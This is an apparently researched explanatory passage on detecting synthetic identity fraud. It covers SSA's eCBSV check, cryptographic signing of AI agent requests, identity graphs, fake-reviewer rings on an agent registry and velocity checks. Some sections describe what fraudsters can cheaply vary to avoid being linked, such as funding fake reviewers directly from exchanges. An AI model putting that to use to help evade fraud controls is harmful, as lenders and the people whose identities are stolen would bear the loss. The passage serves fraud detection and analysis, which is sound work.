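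Since then, lenders have been able to tell little from the digits. The SSA still never issues numbers that begin with 000, 666 or anything from 900 to 999, or that have 00 as the group or 0000 at the end, but nine random digits have an 89 percent chance of avoiding all of these. The SSA has stopped updating the High Group List, but if a number's area and group are not on it, the SSA either issued the number after the change or never issued it. A number issued after the change would be odd for a 30-year-old copywriter, though not for a recent immigrant. The Federal Reserve's *Mitigating Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2020) lists a number issued after 2011 as a warning sign.

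### Asking the SSA directly

The Social Security Administration already had a paper service that compared a name, Social Security number and date of birth with its records. The Federal Reserve dates the service to 2008, but *Actions Needed to Help Ensure Success of Electronic Verification Service* (2024), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, dates it to 2002. A company paid $5,000 to enrol and a further fee for each check. It also needed the number holder's ink signature every time, which is inconvenient for a lender that takes applications online.

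In 2018 Congress ordered an electronic version, called eCBSV. The SSA launched it for a few pilot users in June 2020 and opened enrolment to all eligible firms in February 2022. The applicant first gives consent, for instance by clicking a button, for a named lender to make a single check within a set number of days. The lender or its service provider sends the SSA the number, name and date of birth, and almost immediately receives a "yes" or a "no". The reply also indicates whether the SSA has recorded the number holder's death.

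Since 31 May 2025, a "no" response has included which detail did not match, according to the Social Security Administration's *Addendum to the Supporting Statement*. The lender is not allowed to tell the applicant which one it was. Otherwise, someone with a stolen name and number but no birth date could keep trying dates until one matched.

The SSA sees neither the applicant nor the consent form, which the company keeps for five years. When Sam applies, the fraudster agrees to the check, and the child whose number it is knows nothing about it. The check therefore shows that three pieces of data belong together, but not that they belong to the applicant. The SSA's *Supporting Statement for Electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV)* likewise states that a match does not prove that people are who they claim to be.

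Lenders use the service much less than the SSA expected. In November 2020 the SSA forecast 123 direct users and 1.1 billion checks for fiscal 2021. In fiscal 2023 the service had 25 direct users, who made 76.8 million checks. About 87 percent of these were on behalf of some 946 financial institutions that went through an intermediary. In fiscal 2024 the numbers fell to 21 direct users and 58 million checks.

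Price is part of the explanation. The law makes users pay the full cost of the service, so the SSA raised its fees when few firms joined. Several firms told GAO that they had responded by checking mainly their riskier applicants. The SSA has since cut the fees. From April 2025, a year's subscription costs between $5,100 for up to 10,000 checks and $5.9 million for up to 200 million. A firm that uses its full allowance pays 51 cents a check in the lowest tier and 3 cents in the highest, but all users combined make fewer than 200 million checks a year.

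Before the cuts, one firm complained to GAO that alternatives such as credit reports cost about half as much. But credit reports are a poor substitute here, because Sam's creator knows how to influence them.

Only financial institutions and their service providers may use eCBSV, and only for credit or other purposes the Fair Credit Reporting Act allows. In January 2026 the Social Security Administration gave GAO a plan to admit other users by June, but its *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service* page still lists the restriction.

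### Which identities the check catches

Whether the check works depends on which details the fraudster has made up:

| Details submitted | Likely answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A number the SSA never issued | No | Caught |
| A child's number with an invented name and birth date (Sam) | No | Caught |
| A child's number, name and true birth date | Yes | The birth date shows that the applicant is a minor |
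| A real adult's details with a slightly altered name | Possibly yes | May get through |
| A dead person's number, name and birth date | Yes, with a death flag if the SSA has recorded the death | Caught if the record is up to date |
| A living adult's number, name and birth date, with the fraudster's phone and address | Yes | Missed |

The check is excellent against Sam. It also makes children's numbers much less useful, since the only matching birth date belongs to someone too young to borrow. It is less reliable against altered names because the SSA tolerates some spelling differences. Some firms wanted more detail on how the matching works, but SSA officials told GAO they had no plans to explain it, partly because fraudsters could exploit the information.

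The last row of the table is ordinary identity theft. The Federal Reserve's experts expected fraudsters to turn to it as lenders got better at stopping synthetic identities. Lenders would still gain something from that shift, because a real adult may notice the debt and complain.

Some synthetic identities never face the check. It applies only to new accounts, so a fraudster who used a synthetic identity to get a credit card before the lender joined the service can keep the card. A fraudster can also start with a business that has no access to the service, such as a phone company, and build up a record there.

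The death flag depends on the Social Security Administration's (SSA) own records, which have had large gaps. In October, the SSA announced that it had added 17 million missing dates of death (*Social Security Corrects Tens of Millions of Files*, 2026). Before that, a fraudster who used one of those people's details could have received a "yes" with no warning. The clean-up also filled in citizenship data on about 25 million records, which does not affect eCBSV. Robles (2026), in *SSA ‘corrects’ millions of Social Security Number database files*, reports that at least one group has raised concerns about the clean-up. The SSA has also listed living people as dead, and in July its Office of the Inspector General (2026) reported on how staff correct those records.

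### When a real person gets a "no"

Ten of the 16 firms that GAO interviewed said that a plain "no" was hard to interpret. It may mean fraud, a mistyped digit, or a customer who applied as Bob when SSA records list him as Robert. One firm limited its use of the service to avoid turning away legitimate customers.

eCBSV appears to have no official error rate, and outsiders are unlikely to produce one because the user agreement forbids firms from publishing any analysis of their results. The SSA adopted performance measures for the service after GAO's audit, but the ones GAO lists cover things such as uptime, response times and enrolment. None of them measures how many synthetic identities the service stops or how many real people it rejects.

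The nearest evidence comes from other systems that compare outside data with the same records. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Numident Verification Systems* (2026) examined 13.9 billion such comparisons over five years, of which 9 percent failed. The failure rate ranged from 2 to 13 percent across systems. In one case, a system rejected a death report because of a spelling difference like "Ginnie" and "Jinnie", and the SSA then overpaid about $46,908 in benefits.

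The auditors picked 30 failed reports by judgement, not at random, and found that better matching rules could have matched every one. Because of how the reports were chosen, this does not show that most failures are mistakes. When the SSA ran 300 failed wage reports through a more flexible program, only seven matched with at least 90 percent confidence, and four of those were among the reports the auditors had picked.

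Even a low error rate would matter to a lender. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, 10 of them synthetic, a check that wrongly failed 2 percent of the real applicants would reject about 20 real people and at most 10 fakes. As with a shallow credit file, the sensible response to a "no" is to ask for more evidence, and the lender can now use the name of the failed detail to decide what to ask for.

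### How an agent signs a request

No agency issues numbers to AI agents as the SSA does to people, but an operator can give its agent a cryptographic key. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, published a general method for signing web requests in 2024, called HTTP Message Signatures. Web Bot Auth applies that method to bots and agents. If the café owner's shopping service used it to order her coffee grinder, the process would go as follows:

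1. The shopping service generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign. Anyone can check the signatures with the public key, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from it.
2. The service publishes the public key in a directory at a standard address on its own website.
3. When the agent contacts the shop, the service's software puts together a short text that includes the shop's domain name, the time, an expiry time and a label for the key. It signs this text and attaches the signature to the request.
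4. The shop gets the public key from the directory, rebuilds the text from the request it received, and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed a signed part. The shop also rejects the request if the expiry time has passed.

This is much safer than a Social Security number in one respect, because the private key never leaves the operator. People have to reveal a Social Security number to use it, so every lender that stores it can leak it, and Sam's came from a data breach. A thief who stole the shop's entire database would find only old signatures and public keys, which cannot be used to sign a new order. The shop also does not have to contact anyone each time it checks a signature, because it can keep a copy of the directory.

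The signature protects only what the operator includes in it. If the signed text has the shop's domain name but not the order, the shop knows that the service signed a request to it, but not that the service agreed to buy this grinder at this price. The operator can fix this by also signing a short code computed from the order, which changes if the order does. Someone who copies a signed request could also reuse it before it expires, unless the shop keeps track of the requests it has accepted.

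Even with these precautions, a valid signature shows only that the sender could use the private key. It is not evidence of good conduct, because a fraudster can buy a domain name for a few dollars, publish a key and sign every request correctly. It also does not show whether two agents are separate, because one operator can publish a hundred keys on a hundred domains and a thousand instances can share a single key.

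Signatures are still useful because they stop an impostor from posing as a well-known shopping service and let a shop connect today's request with last month's. But the operator is vouching for itself, as if Sam had printed an identity card and then opened an office to confirm it was genuine. For the equivalent of an issuer check, the shop needs someone independent to say who holds the key or what software is using it.

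### Who could issue an agent's identity

The model's developer can say which model the agent uses if the agent runs it on the developer's servers. The developer then receives every request to the model and knows which customer account pays, but it probably does not know that the café owner wanted a grinder. If the operator downloads an open-weight model instead, the developer cannot see how it is used, and a shop would have to infer the model from the agent's behaviour.

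A hosting company, whose computers run the agent, is the closest thing to a witness because it can record when each instance starts and stops and which software the operator loaded. But it may know only the customer's account and credit card, and the customer can spread its agents over several hosts. An operator that runs the agent on its own computer is its own host, so its statement about the software is no stronger evidence than its signature.

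Governments know little about software, but they already register companies, and the bank identification rule relies on this. For a business customer, a bank may accept certified articles of incorporation or a government-issued licence. A state could similarly link an agent's key to a company. The shop would then know which company to pursue, although this would not help much if it were a shell company.

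Payment networks are probably the most practical issuers for ordinary shopping. The bank behind the café owner's card has already had to identify her, and the network can tell the shop that the card is valid and that she authorised this agent to use it. Card networks are building know-your-agent schemes on this basis. They have little reason to know which model the agent runs, but a shop hardly needs that information to sell one coffee grinder.

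In each case the shop relies on someone else's check. The identification rule also lets a bank rely on another financial institution's identity check, but only if doing so is reasonable, a federal regulator supervises the other institution, and that institution signs a contract to certify every year that it is doing the work. A host or model developer that issued identities to agents would not automatically meet any of these conditions. Without a contract, a shop that relied on a careless issuer might have no claim against it.

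The wholesaler with the confidential price list needs more than one issuer, because it wants the host or developer to confirm the software and a company register to confirm the operator. Each statement could be true but the combination false, if a fraudster paired a reputable company's registration with an agent the company had never heard of. Sam's identity has the same flaw, since the Social Security number is real but belongs to someone else. The SSA can catch Sam because it holds the number, name and birth date in one record. Separate issuers of agent identities have no such record, so their statements would have to refer to the same key, and each issuer would have to check that its own customer controlled that key.

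Someone also has to pay for all this. The SSA's experience suggests that a fee for every check would be a mistake, since lenders responded to high fees by checking fewer people. Signed statements partly avoid this problem, because the operator can pay once for a statement that any number of shops can then verify for almost nothing. But this makes the operator the issuer's customer, and the operator would prefer an issuer that asks few questions.

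### Birth certificates for software

Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, raised the same problem at a conference on 10 August 2026. Secure government networks normally give each user as little access as possible, but an agent that works alone may need a great deal. Cossa argued that the government has to "start with a common identity system", which its agencies do not yet share. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) calls this a digital birth certificate for people, devices and agents, which appears to be the reporter's own phrase. Cossa's office planned to start testing identity tools in the autumn.

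The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also working on agent identity. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents, control what they may do and record their actions, mostly by adapting existing standards for software and user accounts. The paper invited comments on a possible demonstration project, so it was an early step and not a standard. Its examples were agents that organisations use internally.

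Checking an agent's identity is easier inside an organisation. An intelligence agency can decide which agents run on its network, give each one an identity and switch off any that lack one. A shop on the open internet has no such control and has to deal with agents whose operators it doesn't know.

The comparison with a birth certificate also fails in several ways. A birth happens once, usually in front of a doctor or midwife who has no reason to lie about it, whereas an operator can start an agent as many times as they want, often with no outside witness. If the operator copies the key along with the agent, a shop can't tell which copy is the original, and there may not be an original. Special hardware can prevent anyone from copying the key, but a thousand instances could still use that hardware to sign their requests.

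An agent can also change after it receives its certificate. If the wholesaler's customer gets a certificate on Monday and replaces the model on Tuesday, the key still works. An issuer could include a code computed from the agent's software, so that any change would cause a mismatch. Someone other than the operator would have to compute the code. But every honest update would also produce a "no", just as a new married name can when someone applies for a loan, and an operator may update an agent every week, far more often than people change their names.

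One solution is to issue certificates that expire quickly. A host could give each instance a certificate when it starts, valid for one hour. The host would then have a record of every start, and an updated agent would need a new certificate. An abandoned agent would lose its identity without anyone having to report it, so the issuer would not build up millions of unrecorded deaths as the SSA did. Hourly expiry would be impractical for a Social Security number, but software can renew a certificate automatically.

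This works only for agents on hosts that the shop trusts, and it gives the shop nothing permanent to attach a debt or a reputation to. For that, the shop needs the operator's identity. A company's incorporation is more like a birth than an agent's launch is, because it happens once, a public registrar records it, and copying the company's agent does not create a second company. But incorporation is much easier to repeat than a birth, and the holding company that sent the hospital three bids had done it three times.

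## Identity graphs: finding identities that share an operator

An issuer check covers one identity at a time, so a lender has to compare applications to discover that the same person is behind fifty of them. Someone who runs fifty synthetic identities must receive their post, answer their phones and collect their money. A separate address, phone and bank account for each would be expensive, so fraudsters tend to reuse them. Lenders find this reuse with an identity graph, a network that links applications, accounts or agents by the identity elements they share.

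### Six applications

A graph consists of nodes, which are the things a lender wants to compare, and edges, which join pairs of nodes. In the simplest identity graph, each application is a node, and an edge joins two applications that share an identity element. Suppose a lender receives these six applications, each in a different name:

| Application | Phone | Address | Social Security number |
|---|---|---|---|
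| A | Phone 1 | 12 Elm Street | Number 1 |
| B | Phone 1 | 40 Oak Road | Number 2 |
| C | Phone 2 | 40 Oak Road | Number 3 |
| D | Phone 3 | Park Towers | Number 3 |
| E | Phone 4 | Park Towers | Number 4 |
| F | Phone 5 | 7 Mill Lane | Number 5 |

In a graph of six applications, A and B share a phone, B and C share a house, C and D share a Social Security number, D and E live in the same apartment block, and F shares nothing with the others. Each application is a node, and an edge joins any two that share a detail. A connected component is a group of nodes in which a path of edges leads from any node to any other, and no edge leads out of the group. Here A to E form one component, and F forms another by itself. To find the components, a computer starts at any application, adds every application joined to it, then every application joined to those, and continues until it finds no new ones.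 It then starts again from an application it has not yet reached.

A and D have no details in common, so a lender that compared only those two would miss the connection through B and C. A fraudster can therefore avoid reusing details on any two applications that a lender is likely to compare, and still leave a chain that joins them. But a single bad edge can also put unrelated people in the same group. E may just be D's neighbour, and if the lender drops the edge between them, E is unconnected, like F.

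A lender can also make each phone number or address its own node and connect applications to it. A phone number on 100 applications then adds 100 edges, whereas connecting every pair of those applications directly would add 4,950.

### How much a shared detail proves

Two statisticians, Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, published the standard way of weighing such links in *A Theory for Record Linkage* in 1969. They wanted to decide whether records in two files described the same person, but their formula works equally well for deciding whether the same person submitted two applications. Let *m* be the probability that two applications share an element if one person is behind both, and *u* the probability that they share it if they are unrelated. A match on that element has the weight

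log₂(*m*/*u*)

The unit is the bit, and each bit doubles the odds that one person is behind both applications.

Suppose *m* is 0.9 and 1 in 10,000 unrelated applicants would give Phone 1. The match between A and B is worth log₂(0.9/0.0001), or about 13 bits. If 1 in 100 of the lender's applicants live in Park Towers, the match between D and E is worth only log₂(0.9/0.01), or about 6.5 bits. For a Social Security number, *u* is little more than the rate of typing errors, because two people should never have the same one. The match between C and D is therefore very strong evidence that something is wrong.

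Whether 13 bits is enough depends on how common fraud rings are. If one ring submits 1 in 100 of the lender's applications, two applications picked at random will both come from the ring about once in 10,000 times. In bits, those starting odds are −13.3, and the shared phone adds about 13, so the probability that A and B share an operator is about 47 percent. For D and E, it is still below 1 percent.

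A chain of links is less likely to hold than each link on its own. If the house on Oak Road is as rare among applicants as Phone 1, B and C also have a 47 percent chance of belonging together, and the chance that the whole chain from A to D holds is about 22 percent. An algorithm that only finds connected components doesn't account for this difference, so it groups A with D just as it groups C with D. The lender can reduce this error by removing weak edges before looking for components.

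If two applications share several elements, the lender adds the weights. A second 13-bit match would raise the odds for A and B to about 8,000 to 1. But adding the weights is correct only if the elements are independent, and for honest people they often aren't. If half of the honest pairs who live together also share a phone number, a shared phone adds less than one bit once the lender knows that two applicants share a house. A lender that ignored this dependence would mistake many married couples for fraud rings.

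The weights change when fraudsters take more care. If a ring changes phones so often that two of its applications share a number only one time in ten, *m* is 0.1. A shared phone still adds 10 bits, which is good evidence that two applicants belong together. But the weight of a mismatch, log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), goes from −3.3 bits to about −0.15, so different phones are almost no evidence that the applicants are separate.

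### What lenders look for

The Federal Reserve advises lenders to look for several applications from one device or one IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). Its other warning signs include shared phones, postal addresses and Social Security numbers, and addresses near large international airports or shipping areas.

One of its warning signs for a possible fraud network is a group of people who appear as authorised users on several accounts but have no surname or city in common. Relatives who appear on each other's cards probably share a surname or live in the same city. If the users share neither, the lender should wonder whether someone sold them their places on the accounts.

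A graph is also useful after a loss. If a lender recognises that Sam, the invented copywriter, was a fraud, it can search for other accounts with Sam's address or Social Security number, including accounts that are still paying on time. If the lender instead records Sam's debt as an ordinary default, nobody has a reason to search. The Federal Reserve points out that the fraudster can try to use Sam again once the default drops off Sam's credit file.

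### Two rings in New Jersey

In February 2013, federal prosecutors in New Jersey charged 18 people over one of the largest credit card frauds the Justice Department had ever prosecuted. According to *Eighteen People Charged In International, $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Scam*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, the ring invented more than 7,000 people, obtained more than 25,000 credit cards and caused more than $200 million in confirmed losses. It collected the invented people's post at more than 1,800 "drop addresses", including houses, apartments and post office boxes. It also set up dozens of sham companies, ran up charges on their card terminals and used them as furnishers to report false credit histories to the bureaus. Several jewellery shops put through fake sales and split the proceeds.

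The ring spent millions of dollars on drop addresses and credit reports but still had nearly four identities for every address. Kumar (2013), in *$200m credit card fraud*, describes one false identity, "Arif Afaq", whose Social Security number belonged to a six-year-old boy and who shared an address with at least two other false identities. A bank that noticed the shared address might have suspected a ring, but three or four adults at one address could just as easily be a family or housemates.

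Somebody had to collect the money that thousands of invented people borrowed, and it passed through far fewer bank accounts than there were identities. Investigators traced $60 million through 169 accounts that belonged to the defendants, the sham companies and the shops. According to Kumar, seven false identities connected one of the alleged leaders to 163 cards with more than $1.3 million in bad debts and charges.

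Prosecutors did not disclose which link first exposed the ring. Payment processors closed some of the sham companies' accounts for fraud, but the ring formed new companies and applied for new terminals. The investigation took more than 18 months. Judges sentenced 22 defendants, according to RLS Media.

A smaller New Jersey case shows much more clearly how investigators join identities together. In *United States of America v. Shahid Akhtar* (2019), a criminal complaint in the federal district court there, a postal inspector accused four people of a card fraud that cost banks more than $2.5 million. The complaint contains allegations, not findings, and refers to the identities by their initials. The inspector described these links:

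- Someone had rented four mailboxes with fake driving licences, all of which carried a photograph of the same defendant. One box was in the name of A.S. and another in the name of A.A.
- Someone had opened a bank account for A.A. from an IP address at the apartment complex where another defendant lived.
- Cards in the names of A.S., M.K. and F.M. had all paid the same sham company.

A.S. and A.A. used different mailboxes and the Social Security numbers of different children, so a bank had little reason to connect their applications. The photograph links A.S. to A.A., and the sham company links A.S. to M.K. and F.M., which puts all four names in one component. The IP address, as with Park Towers, would have been weak evidence by itself, since many residents may have used it. But the defendant who lived there allegedly also shopped with two of A.A.'s cards.

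No bank could have drawn this graph from its own records. The mailbox company had the photographs, and the accounts in the four names were spread across five banks. The inspector could obtain records from all of them and have colleagues follow the suspects to cash machines and branches. A lender with a few seconds to decide on an application can do neither.

### How well graph methods work

There is some published evidence on connected components, though not from lending. *Connecting The Dots To Combat Collective Fraud* (Wu and Chen, 2021) studied a company that paid customers a bonus for inviting ten new ones. Wu and Chen found the connected components in a graph of 93,237 accounts and 74,354 invitations, then looked for suspicious shapes. Real customers invite varying numbers of friends, most of whom invite nobody. A fraudster's program tends to create exactly ten accounts, claim the bonus,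 and use one of the ten to invite the next batch, which produces a long, very regular chain.

Wu and Chen flagged components for long chains, regular numbers of invitations, several accounts per handset, and bonuses that mostly went to someone other than the inviter. They also used two simple counts that did not require components, such as three or more accounts on one handset. The simple counts flagged 5,718 accounts, and all the methods together flagged 33,346. They checked the results against risk scores that the Chinese technology company Tencent assigns to phone numbers. By that standard, 94.7 percent of the flagged accounts were fraudulent, and they included 81.9 percent of the fraudulent accounts.

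These are good results, but Tencent's scores are another company's estimate of who is a fraudster, and Wu worked for TigerGraph, which sells the database that the study used. Fraud was also unusually common. If the percentages refer to all 33,346 flagged accounts, about 41 percent of the company's accounts were fraudulent, and the method wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the honest ones. At the same rates, a lender with 1,000 applicants, 10 of them synthetic, would catch 8 of the synthetic identities but also flag 32 real people, so four out of five flagged applicants would be real people.

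A graph neural network uses the details of each account as well as the links between accounts. Each account starts with a list of numbers, such as typing speed and the number of recent logins. The network combines these with the numbers of linked accounts, using weights it learns from known examples. After three rounds, the result for one account depends on accounts up to three links away. The method can therefore identify an account that behaves like a known fraud even if the two share no phone or address.

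*Identifying Linked Fraudulent Activities Using GraphConvolution Network* (Shrivastava and Pathan, 2021) tested a graph convolution network on 2,356 accounts, which it divided into three fraud rings and one honest group. The network was given 50 labelled accounts from each group. It found 92.6 percent of the fraudulent accounts, and 84.4 percent of the accounts it flagged were fraudulent. XGBoost, a widely used machine-learning method that did not use the links between accounts, found 72.4 percent, and 62.0 percent of the accounts it flagged were fraudulent. A method that used only the links split the accounts into 38 groups instead of four.

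But Shrivastava and Pathan generated all the accounts at random and gave the members of each ring similar behaviour, the pattern their network is designed to detect. About 24 percent of the accounts were fraudulent, again far more than a lender would expect. And the fraud they modelled was account takeover, in which a criminal breaks into real people's accounts, so the test is only weak evidence about synthetic identities.

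Lenders publish almost nothing about how often their graphs link innocent people. The Federal Reserve warns that relying on a single characteristic can produce false positives, but it gives no rate. An honest applicant in a crowded apartment block cannot find out how much the address counts against them.

### Linking reviewers by who funded them

Xiong and colleagues applied the same idea to ERC-8004, the public registry where anyone can rate an AI agent for a few cents or less. To use a new blockchain account, a reviewer normally needs someone to send it a little of that blockchain's currency to pay fees, and that payment is public. Xiong and colleagues therefore drew an edge from each reviewer's account to the account that first sent it money, and followed these edges back as far as they could. If one account funded a second, which funded a third, all three belong to one tree.

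They flagged reviewers whose money came from a common source as likely Sybils, meaning one party posing as many. They also connected groups across blockchains when the same address appeared on more than one. They did not count smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, as funders, because many unrelated people may use the same one. They then removed the flagged reviewers' ratings to see what was left:

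| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect of flagged ratings on agents that kept other ratings | +11.0 points | −9.1 points | −0.2 points |

Only the Ethereum results look much like paid praise. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings raised scores and affected 81 percent of the rated agents that declared a service, but only 9 percent of those with no link to a registration file. On BSC, the flagged ratings lowered the typical score, which few agent owners would pay for. On Base, flagged reviewers rated almost everything, including agents whose registrations were empty. Xiong and colleagues think automated programs wrote many of these ratings. Their graph links reviewers to one another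 but not to the owners of the agents they rated, so it cannot show who wanted the ratings.

Some groups are very suspicious. On Ethereum, one account funded nine reviewers who wrote 90 ratings of three agents. The published figures imply that each reviewer rated all three agents, on average more than three times each. Of the 90 scores, 89 percent were 100. On BSC, one account funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all ratings on that blockchain. Most of their scores were exactly 70.

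On Base, 80 accounts each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them made no further transactions. These 80 had received their first money through a smart contract, so the rule that flagged the other reviewers could have missed them. Xiong and colleagues found them by tracing who operated the contract.

### When strangers share a funder

Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, a company that sells it for ordinary money. An exchange may send withdrawals to thousands of customers from one account. That account is often not a smart contract, so excluding contracts would not remove it. Xiong and colleagues describe no step for excluding exchange accounts, either in the main text or in the appendices, and they report no test of how often they linked unrelated reviewers.

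Two strangers who withdrew money from the same exchange could therefore look like one operator. Following the money back through several accounts makes this more likely, because everyone whose funds lead back to the exchange is in the same tree. If the exchange uses one address on several blockchains, its customers on all of those blockchains may be grouped together too.

The payment data give another reason for caution. On Base, 770 ratings came with a declared proof of payment. Xiong and colleagues flagged 713 of them and take this as a sign that reviewers can put anything in the proof field. But they also found that 669 ratings on Base contained a code that led to a real payment. Even if all 57 unflagged ratings are among those, at least about 600 of the flagged ratings must point to real payments.

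Some fraudsters may have paid themselves or copied the code of someone else's payment. And some of the flagged reviewers may have been real customers. All but one of the 669 payments went through the same marketplace's escrow contract, which holds a buyer's money until the seller has done the work. If that marketplace also put a little starting money into new customers' accounts, those customers would all share a first funder without knowing one another.

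Fellegi and Sunter's weights would help here. Suppose, for illustration, that one large exchange was the first funder of 1 in 5 unrelated reviewers. A shared link to it would have a weight of log₂(0.9/0.2), or about 2 bits, while a link to a private account that had funded only 20 others would have a much larger weight. Since blockchain payments are public, anyone could count how many accounts each funder has paid and set the weights accordingly. Lenders have no equivalent public record of who shares a phone.

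Until someone does this, the 73.5, 59.2 and 90.6 percent are most safely read as the shares of reviewers who had a common source of money. Nobody has measured how many of these reviewers were unrelated. The conclusion about BSC is the most secure, because a single group of 20 reviewers wrote most of the ratings there, including 6,295 in one 24-hour period, and 20 independent customers would be unlikely to do that. The figure for Base is harder to judge because it covers about 2,800 reviewers, and the only Base group that Xiong and colleagues describe in detail has 80 accounts.

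False links would matter more if a registry acted on them automatically. Xiong and colleagues recommend extending ERC-8004's ban on self-rating to every account in the agent owner's funding group. If the groups included exchanges, an exchange's customer could lose the right to rate an agent just because the agent's owner had used the same exchange.

But ignoring exchanges would make it easy for fraudsters to hide. They could send each fake reviewer its first money directly from an exchange, for one withdrawal fee per account. Only the exchange could see that one customer had made all the withdrawals.

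### What an operator can cheaply change

A graph can only reveal a shared operator if the operator reuses something that unrelated operators rarely share. For agents, the main candidates compare roughly as follows:

| Element | Cost of a different one for each agent | Why unrelated agents may share it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, description or cryptographic key | Almost nothing | Owners copy the same template |
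| IP address | Low | They use the same host or privacy service |
| Hosting account | Low to moderate | A platform runs agents for many customers |
| Source of funds | Low with cryptocurrency, higher with bank accounts | They use the same exchange or platform |
| Payout account | High if a bank checks the holder | A marketplace collects payments for its sellers |
| Legal owner | A registration fee and paperwork for each company | A platform owns the agents its customers use |

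Descriptions are nearly useless for linking agents to a shared operator. On ERC-8004, 49,187 agents have the same description once their own names are removed, and almost all of them are on BSC. A graph that joined agents by description would put about half of BSC's agents in one component. Yet ownership on BSC is widely spread, and the top 1 percent of accounts hold only 12 percent of agents. One operator may have used thousands of accounts, or thousands of people may have accepted a platform's standard text, and the description alone is not enough to tell which.

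IP addresses are not much better. PYMNTS reported that the Justice Department accused a businessman of using shell companies to obtain 800,000 IP addresses, which he leased or sold to clients. An operator who rents from such a supplier can give each agent its own address. Honest agents may also share an address because they run on the same cloud service. A shared hosting account is a stronger link than a shared address, but normally only the hosting company knows which agents use which account.

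Even the registration record can mislead. An account associated with Nookplot, a platform that registers agents, received 6,975 agent identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. Linking agents by their first owner would merge thousands of apparently separate owners into one.

Payout accounts are more promising, because an operator who wants to profit has to collect the money somewhere. A new blockchain account costs almost nothing, but turning its contents into ordinary money usually requires an account with a bank or exchange that checks its customers. The New Jersey defendants allegedly opened bank accounts under false names and withdrew cash, which meant visiting branches where inspectors could watch them. An agent's operator could also open payout accounts with synthetic identities, but each identity would have to pass the bank's checks.

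But payout links tend to appear late. An agent's funding source may be visible before the agent does anything, while its payout account may be uninformative until customers have paid. In the 2019 case, the sham company linked three names only after their cards had been used there. A shop deciding whether to accept an agent's first order can use the funding link, if it can see it. A marketplace that holds sellers' earnings for a week can also compare payout accounts before releasing the money.

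A shared operator isn't necessarily a sign of fraud, either. The café owner's shopping service may run thousands of agents from one hosting account, each for a different customer. A shop that treated them all as one buyer would turn away real customers, so it also needs to know whom each agent acts for.

The hospital that received three bids from one holding company has the opposite problem. The three agents could have different keys, hosts and bank accounts, so no graph of technical details would link them. The hospital may still find the companies' common owner in a company register, if the register records owners accurately. To hide its ownership, the holding company would have to put the shares in someone else's name and trust that person not to keep them.

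## Velocity checks: counting how often an identity element is used

An identity graph can reveal that 15 applications share a phone number, but 15 applications in ten years are much less worrying than 15 in a day. Lenders therefore also measure an element's velocity, which is the number of events, usually applications or payments, that use it within a set time. In *Velocity Checks*, Socure, which sells identity checks, suggests that two applications from one device in 24 hours may be normal, but ten for ten different people may deserve a review.

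### Velocity and relative velocity

Some elements are always busy. A large hall of residence may produce several applications every day without any fraud. To allow for this, lenders also calculate relative velocity, the recent rate divided by the longer-run rate. If an element appears on *c* applications in the last *s* days and on *C* applications in the last *L* days, then

relative velocity = (*c*/*s*) / (*C*/*L*)

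Suppose a phone number appears on 12 applications today and on 15 in the past thirty days, including today's. Today's rate is 12 a day and the thirty-day rate is 15/30, or 0.5 a day, so the relative velocity is 12/0.5 = 24. The address of a hall of residence that appears on 12 applications today and 360 in thirty days has the same velocity, but its relative velocity is 1.

Relative velocity is misleading for new elements. With these two windows its maximum is 30, and any phone number first seen today reaches it, because 1/(1/30) = 30. An honest applicant's new phone number would therefore look worse than the number with 12 applications. A lender can avoid this by also requiring a minimum count, or by checking how long it has known the element. The fraud model in *Dual-Scale Relational Graph Transformers for Ecosystem-Aware Fraud Detection* (2026) uses counts over 7, 30 and 90 days and the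 fraction of each window that has passed since the element first appeared. For a phone number first seen today, that fraction is close to zero, so there is no real baseline to compare with.

### What to count, for how long, and how many is too many

A lender should count elements that honest applicants share only occasionally. If almost no two applications have the same value, there is nothing to count, and if most of them do, a fraudster's repeats are hard to tell from everyone else's. *Resilient Identity Crime Detection* (Phua, Smith-Miles and colleagues, 2012) tested this on several million real credit applications to 31 organisations over 13 months. Its program chose the two most useful elements each month and did better with those two than with all 19.

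The right window depends on how fast the fraudster works. *GPT-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search for Symbolic Regression in Financial Fraud Detection* (2024) lists eleven standard windows, from 15 minutes to 90 days. Short windows are suited to catching software that submits forms in bursts. But Socure (2025) found that criminals who used stolen identities against government agencies waited from less than a day to 21 days between attacks. A 24-hour window would miss the slower ones. Longer windows also count more legitimate uses, so they need higher thresholds.

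The threshold has to suit the element as well. Suppose honest applications from an apartment block arrive independently, at an average of two a day. Under the Poisson formula, which gives the probability of each count for independent events, the chance of five or more in a day is about 5 percent. A threshold of five would raise a false alarm about every 19 days. For a house that averages one application every 100 days, the chance of two or more in a day is about 1 in 20,000. But a lender that watched 100,000 such houses would still get about five false alarms a day, and more in practice, because couples often apply together.

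Ordinary business can also push counts over a threshold. Phua and colleagues give the example of a bank that promotes a new credit card to women and then receives a surge of applications from them.

Banks often set the threshold by limiting the share of honest customers they wrongly flag. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) reports that clients typically impose such a limit, and it uses 5 percent in its tests on bank account applications. Among 1,000 applicants, 10 of them synthetic, that limit would allow the bank to flag about 50 honest people. These errors may also fall unevenly. The best models in the tests wrongly flagged applicants over 50 at more than three times the rate of younger ones, though the models used many kinds of data, so velocity may not be the cause.

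### Why combinations matter

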